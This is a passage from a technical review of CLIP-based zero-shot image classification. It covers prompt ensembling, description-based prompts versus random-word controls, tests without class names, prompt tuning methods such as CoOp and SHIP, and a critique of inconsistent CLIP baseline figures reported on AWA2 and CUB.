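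The main difference is that ALE learns only W and keeps the visual features and class vectors fixed, whereas CLIP learns all of them, so its training can move the vector for "zebra" closer to pictures of zebras. The wrong answers in CLIP's loss also come from a new random set of captions at each step, while ALE always compares the same seen classes. CLIP's 400 million captions can easily span a text space of 512 dimensions, so the limit set by the span of the seen class vectors is unlikely to matter. But the text encoder can still map an unfamiliar name to the wrong part of that space.

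### Prompts and the cost of having no labels

A class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. The captions CLIP trained on are also rarely single words. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the name alone raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 different prompts added another 3.5 points. The best model reached 76.2%, the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

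Radford and colleagues also compared the classifiers that CLIP makes from text with linear classifiers trained on labelled images. Both kinds are linear and use the same CLIP features, so the difference in accuracy is a fairly direct measure of R − C, the accuracy lost by having a description instead of labels. On most datasets, the classifiers made from text were 10 to 25 percentage points less accurate. The difference was 3 points or less on only five datasets, all of which had accuracies above 90%.

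On average, CLIP classified images about as well with a text prompt as with four labelled images per class. Radford and colleagues suggest this is because a sentence names the concept directly, while a single photograph contains many things that could be the intended one. The number of labelled images per class needed to match a prompt ranged from less than one on a flower dataset and a satellite dataset to an estimated 184 on another.

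### Descriptions and random words

In a method known as DCLIP, Menon and Vondrick had GPT-3 list visual features of each class, such as "a round shape" for a waffle. They then averaged CLIP's scores over prompts that combine the class name with each feature. This was more accurate than using the class name alone, and the features seemed to explain each decision.

In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether the meaning of these descriptions was responsible. Their control, WaffleCLIP, replaces the descriptions with random words and character strings, so a prompt might describe a waffle as "foot loud". The table gives accuracy in per cent for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP.

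| Text for each class | Average of 8 datasets | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 57.3 | 62.0 | 51.3 |
| Name and its own GPT-3 descriptions | 58.6 | 63.1 | 52.5 |
| Name and one random set of GPT-3 descriptions, shared by all classes | 58.2 | 62.9 | 52.6 |
| Name and the descriptions of another class | 55.0 | 59.6 | 52.5 |
| Name and random words and characters | 58.6 | 63.3 | 52.4 |

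Random text helped as much as real descriptions on average. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of DCLIP's gain comes from averaging over many versions of a prompt, which gives a more stable vector for the class name. Adding random noise directly to the text vectors did not help, so the variation has to pass through the text encoder. Using only the best-matching description instead of averaging removed the gain, which suggests that CLIP does not recognise individual features well.

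CLIP makes some use of the descriptions. Swapping descriptions between classes lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.5 points, to below the accuracy with class names alone. On the bird dataset CUB, however, the swap made no difference, although details such as bill shape should matter most for birds.

Roth and colleagues found that meaning did help in two ways. Naming the general category, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle", raised the eight-dataset average from 57.3% to 59.0%, with the largest gain on satellite images, whose labels include vague words such as "Industrial". GPT-3 descriptions also changed more individual predictions than random words did. Combining descriptions, random words and categories gave the highest average, 60.2%, compared with 59.5% without the descriptions. More than half of that 0.7-point gain came from the satellite images.

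Later methods have produced larger gains, partly by adding other names for each class. In *S³*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that very similar photographs in CLIP-style training data can have quite different captions, such as "swivel stools" and "office chair remodel". Their method uses a language model to generate synonyms and visual features for each class, and combines them into many sentences. It discards sentences whose vectors lie outside the main group, then compares an image with the average vector of the sentences around its closest match.

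With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, which divides images into smaller patches than ViT-B/32, this raised average accuracy on ten datasets from 63.5% to 70.0%, while DCLIP reached 66.0%. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 81.4% on flowers and from 41.4% to 61.5% on satellite images, and these two datasets account for about half of the total gain. A second name for a flower, such as "hellebore" for "lenten rose", may connect the class to many more training captions, and any resulting gain would come from better names rather than from recognising attributes.

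### Tests without the class name

Removing the class name tests more directly whether CLIP can use a description. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared the quality of descriptions with the accuracy they gave and found clear trends only after it removed the class names. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) kept the name in one prompt but removed it from the descriptions. Random strings then brought no gain, so any improvement had to come from the meaning of the descriptions.

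The comparison in *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) includes EmDepart, a classifier designed to learn from documents about the classes. The table gives per-class accuracy as a percentage.

| Model and text | AWA2 | CUB | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without a document | 92.0 | 54.1 | 66.8 |
| CLIP, document with class name | 92.2 | 57.6 | 71.0 |
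| CLIP, document without class name | 47.2 | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| EmDepart, document with class name | 84.8 | 51.9 | 67.3 |
| EmDepart, document without class name | 68.5 | 43.2 | 56.4 |

Without the class name, CLIP lost about half of its accuracy on AWA2 and three quarters on CUB and Flowers. EmDepart lost much less, and was 29 points more accurate than CLIP on unnamed birds. Some of CLIP's loss may be due to its text encoder, which accepts at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words) and was trained on captions, so it is poorly suited to long documents.

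Short descriptions worked much less well without class names. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested DCLIP's short descriptions of class features with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. ImageNet accuracy was 59.5% with names and descriptions but 15.5% with descriptions alone. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the descriptions carry some information, but far less than the names.

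Gare and colleagues blame how the features were chosen. A language model given only the word "strawberry" will write "red", which is wrong for every strawberry in a collection of line drawings. The researchers instead ranked features by how well each one fit labelled training images. Choosing the five best features per class from the same GPT-3 list raised accuracy without class names to 19.4%, and choosing from a larger list raised it to 23.8%. With 16 images per class, a weight for each feature and no limit on the number of features, accuracy reached 45.5%. This is still 10 points below the accuracy with the class name alone, and the method is no longer zero-shot because it requires labelled images.

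Human-annotated attributes did worse than text in TPR, a model built on CLIP. When Chen and colleagues replaced the written descriptions with the datasets' own attribute vectors, H fell from 81.6% to 69.5% on AWA2 and from 32.5% to 23.5% on CUB. The written descriptions name the class, so part of this drop may come from removing the name.

Classifiers such as ALE can recognize an unseen class only through its attributes. CLIP relies mostly on the class name, which captions in its training data have already linked to pictures. This helps with zebras, but for a newly discovered species whose name appears in no caption, only the description would help. Accuracy measured without class names is therefore a better estimate of how well CLIP would recognize such a species.

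### Tuning on some classes and testing on others

CLIP's accuracy on a dataset usually improves with a little training on that dataset. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors that it learns from labelled images, leaving both encoders unchanged. The learned vectors are the same for every class, so they can also be combined with the name of a class that had no training images.

CoCoOp, a 2022 successor to CoOp, introduced a test of how well this transfers. The test splits each dataset's classes into two halves, called base and new. A method trains on 16 images of each base class and is then tested on each half separately, with only that half's classes as possible answers. CoCoOp itself adjusts the learned prompt to each image. The table gives averages over 11 datasets, in per cent, from *Improving Zero-Shot Generalization for CLIP with Synthesized Prompts* (Wang, Liang and colleagues,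 2023).

| Method | Base | New | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 69.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| CoOp | 82.7 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| CoCoOp | 80.5 | 71.7 | 75.8 |
| CoOp with SHIP | 80.0 | 73.7 | 76.7 |
| Tip-Adapter with SHIP | 83.8 | 76.4 | 79.9 |

Compared with untuned CLIP, CoOp gained 13 points on base classes and lost 11 on new ones. This comparison is a better measure of the damage than the gap between CoOp's accuracy on base and new classes, because the new classes happen to be easier and untuned CLIP does better on them. The loss on new classes varied widely, from 0.3 points on ImageNet to 21 on a dataset of human actions.

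The possible answers in this test never include both base and new classes, so a preference for base classes cannot cause the drop in accuracy. CoOp became worse at telling the new classes apart, which calibrated stacking could not repair.

SHIP, the method of Wang and colleagues, generates artificial image features for the new classes. A variational autoencoder compresses the features of a training image into a short code z, and a small network turns z into a vector r. The generator then rebuilds the features with CLIP's own text encoder:

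x̃ = T(p₁ + r, p₂ + r, p₃ + r, p₄ + r, class name)

Here T is the frozen text encoder and p₁ to p₄ are learned prompt vectors. For a new class, SHIP draws z at random and inserts the new class name. CoOp or another tuning method then trains on real features of base classes and artificial features of new ones. Reusing the text encoder raised average accuracy on new classes to 73.7%, from 69.3% with a generator trained from scratch.

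Tip-Adapter adds a linear layer built from labelled image features, and without SHIP it cannot recognise new classes. Tip-Adapter with SHIP beat untuned CLIP by 14.5 points on base classes and 2.2 points on new ones. Like other feature generators, SHIP needs the names of the new classes during training.

### The generalised test after tuning

Wang and colleagues also ran the generalised test. All the methods in the next table use ViT-B/16 and the prompt "a photo of a {class}" or a learned version of it. The methods that need training used all the images of the seen classes here. The figures are percentages.

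| Method | AWA2 U | AWA2 S | AWA2 H | CUB U | CUB S | CUB H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 88.3 | 93.1 | 90.6 | 55.2 | 54.8 | 55.0 |
| CoOp | 72.7 | 95.3 | 82.5 | 49.2 | 63.8 | 55.6 |
| CoOp with SHIP | 84.1 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 57.1 |
| f-VAEGAN on CLIP vectors | 61.2 | 95.9 | 74.7 | 22.5 | 82.2 | 35.3 |

Untuned CLIP has almost no gap between seen and unseen birds, as one would expect from a model that treats the two groups alike. Training on the seen classes creates the gap. On AWA2, CoOp gained 2 points on seen animals and lost 16 on unseen ones, and no tuned version matched the H of untuned CLIP.

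f-VAEGAN, the generator of artificial features described earlier, had the most extreme result, raising accuracy on seen birds by 27 points and lowering it on unseen birds by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that vectors from a short prompt transfer less well than expert attributes. A generator trained on 150 names has to learn how a change in the name vector should change the features, and no part of the vector is labelled "bill" or "wing".

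In *Visual and Semantic Prompt Collaboration for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) use prompt tuning because fine-tuning an image network on a limited number of seen-class images can cause overfitting. They learn a visual prompt that collects information for telling classes apart and a semantic prompt that helps match images to class descriptions. The two prompts mix weakly in the network's early layers and strongly in its deep layers.

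Jiang and colleagues report favourable results against earlier methods in both the conventional and generalised tests. Training fewer weights should reduce overfitting, but it is not enough to prevent it, since CoOp overfits even though it trains only a few prompt vectors. So how the semantic prompt links image features to class descriptions is probably as important as the small number of weights.

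### The disputed CUB figure

In a recent comparison, Ye and colleagues list untuned CLIP at H = 79.6% on AWA2, 29.7% on the bird dataset CUB and 47.8% on SUN, and report that ZeroDiff++ beats it by 12.7, 55.7 and about 22 points. They take this as evidence that task-specific methods remain highly competitive with large vision-language models. But their CUB figure for CLIP is much lower than the 55.0% they listed in the first ZeroDiff paper in 2024, and *SVIP* (2025) also gives 55.0%.

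The 55.0% matches the result that Wang and colleagues obtained with a class-name prompt, including the separate values of U and S, so the later citations are probably copies and not independent measurements. The 29.7% matches the CLIP result in Chen and colleagues' TPR paper, which used the ViT-B/32 encoder instead of ViT-B/16 and replaced attributes with paragraphs written by ChatGPT.

The encoder explains only part of the difference. Switching from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 raised TPR's H on CUB by 8 points, while the two CLIP figures differ by 25 points. Roth and colleagues also used ViT-B/32, with a class-name prompt and all 200 bird species as possible answers, and measured 51.3%.

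The same pattern holds beyond birds. Averaging TPR's accuracies for seen and unseen classes, weighted by the number of classes, gives one accuracy for the whole dataset. The table compares this, in per cent, with Roth and colleagues' class-name results for the same encoder.

| Dataset | CLIP in the TPR paper | CLIP with class-name prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 29.8 | 51.3 |
| Flowers102 | 53.4 | 62.9 |
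| Food101 | 69.3 | 82.6 |
| Oxford Pets | 77.2 | 85.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 43.9 | 58.5 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 16.8 | 25.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 17.2 | 40.8 |
| DTD (textures) | 38.0 | 43.2 |

The TPR figure is lower on all eight datasets, by 13 points on average. The text that CLIP received is a more probable cause than the difference in test photographs, which is unlikely to lower every result.

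Using long descriptions instead of short prompts could explain part of this, but not all of it. Chen and colleagues ran CoOp without the descriptions, and its H on CUB was still only 20.0%, compared with 55.6% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Something else in the set-up, such as the format of the class names, may have lowered both results.

With the class-name figures for CLIP, ZeroDiff++'s lead falls from 56 points to 30 on CUB, and from 13 to less than 2 on AWA2. ZeroDiff++ also adapts to unlabelled test images. The inductive ZeroDiff, which does not, is 27 points ahead of CLIP on CUB but 9 behind on AWA2. Specialised training on 150 bird species thus still helps a lot in recognising the other 50, while CLIP's training on captions is enough for common animals. CLIP's SUN figure comes from the same TPR experiments, so a class-name prompt would probably raise it too.

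Heyden and colleagues list a CLIP baseline with an H of 49.8% on AWA2 and 38.9% on CUB. Published values of H for CLIP on AWA2 therefore range from about 50% to 91%. This range is wider than the differences between most methods compared with CLIP, so a CLIP baseline means little unless the paper reports its encoder and exact prompts.

### Similar and specialised classes

Closely related classes remained difficult even with better models and more captions. In 2021, Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with a classifier trained on labelled images using ResNet-50 features. CLIP was more than 20 points better on cars and food but more than 10 points worse on flowers and aircraft. They suspected that these differences were mainly due to the amount of relevant training data.

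Chen and colleagues' experiments with TPR support this. The next table gives TPR's percentage accuracy on unseen classes in the generalised test when it is built on versions of CLIP trained on different amounts of data.

| Image encoder | Training pairs | AWA2 U | CUB U |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 76.8 | 26.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 78.4 | 37.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 400 million | 83.2 | 35.7 |
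| ViT-B/16 | 2 billion | 81.9 | 48.4 |

Training on five times as many captioned images added 10 to 13 points on birds but made little difference on AWA2. The smaller collection already covered the common animals in AWA2 well, but it probably covered many bird species poorly.

Replacing CLIP with a newer model does not necessarily improve accuracy on every subject. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with CoCa, another model trained on images and text, TPR's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 70.8% on unseen cars but fell slightly, from 26.9% to 26.0%, on unseen birds.

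Text vectors also separate similar classes poorly when the image features come from a different network. In 2026, Heyden and colleagues combined 11 pretrained image classifiers with four CLIP text encoders and predicted the weights for unseen classes from their text vectors. Conventional accuracy was between 60% and 80% on AWA2 but only 22% to 36% on CUB, and no text encoder was consistently best. They attribute the difference to the seen classes, which cover the broad traits of an unseen mammal but not the fine distinctions between birds.
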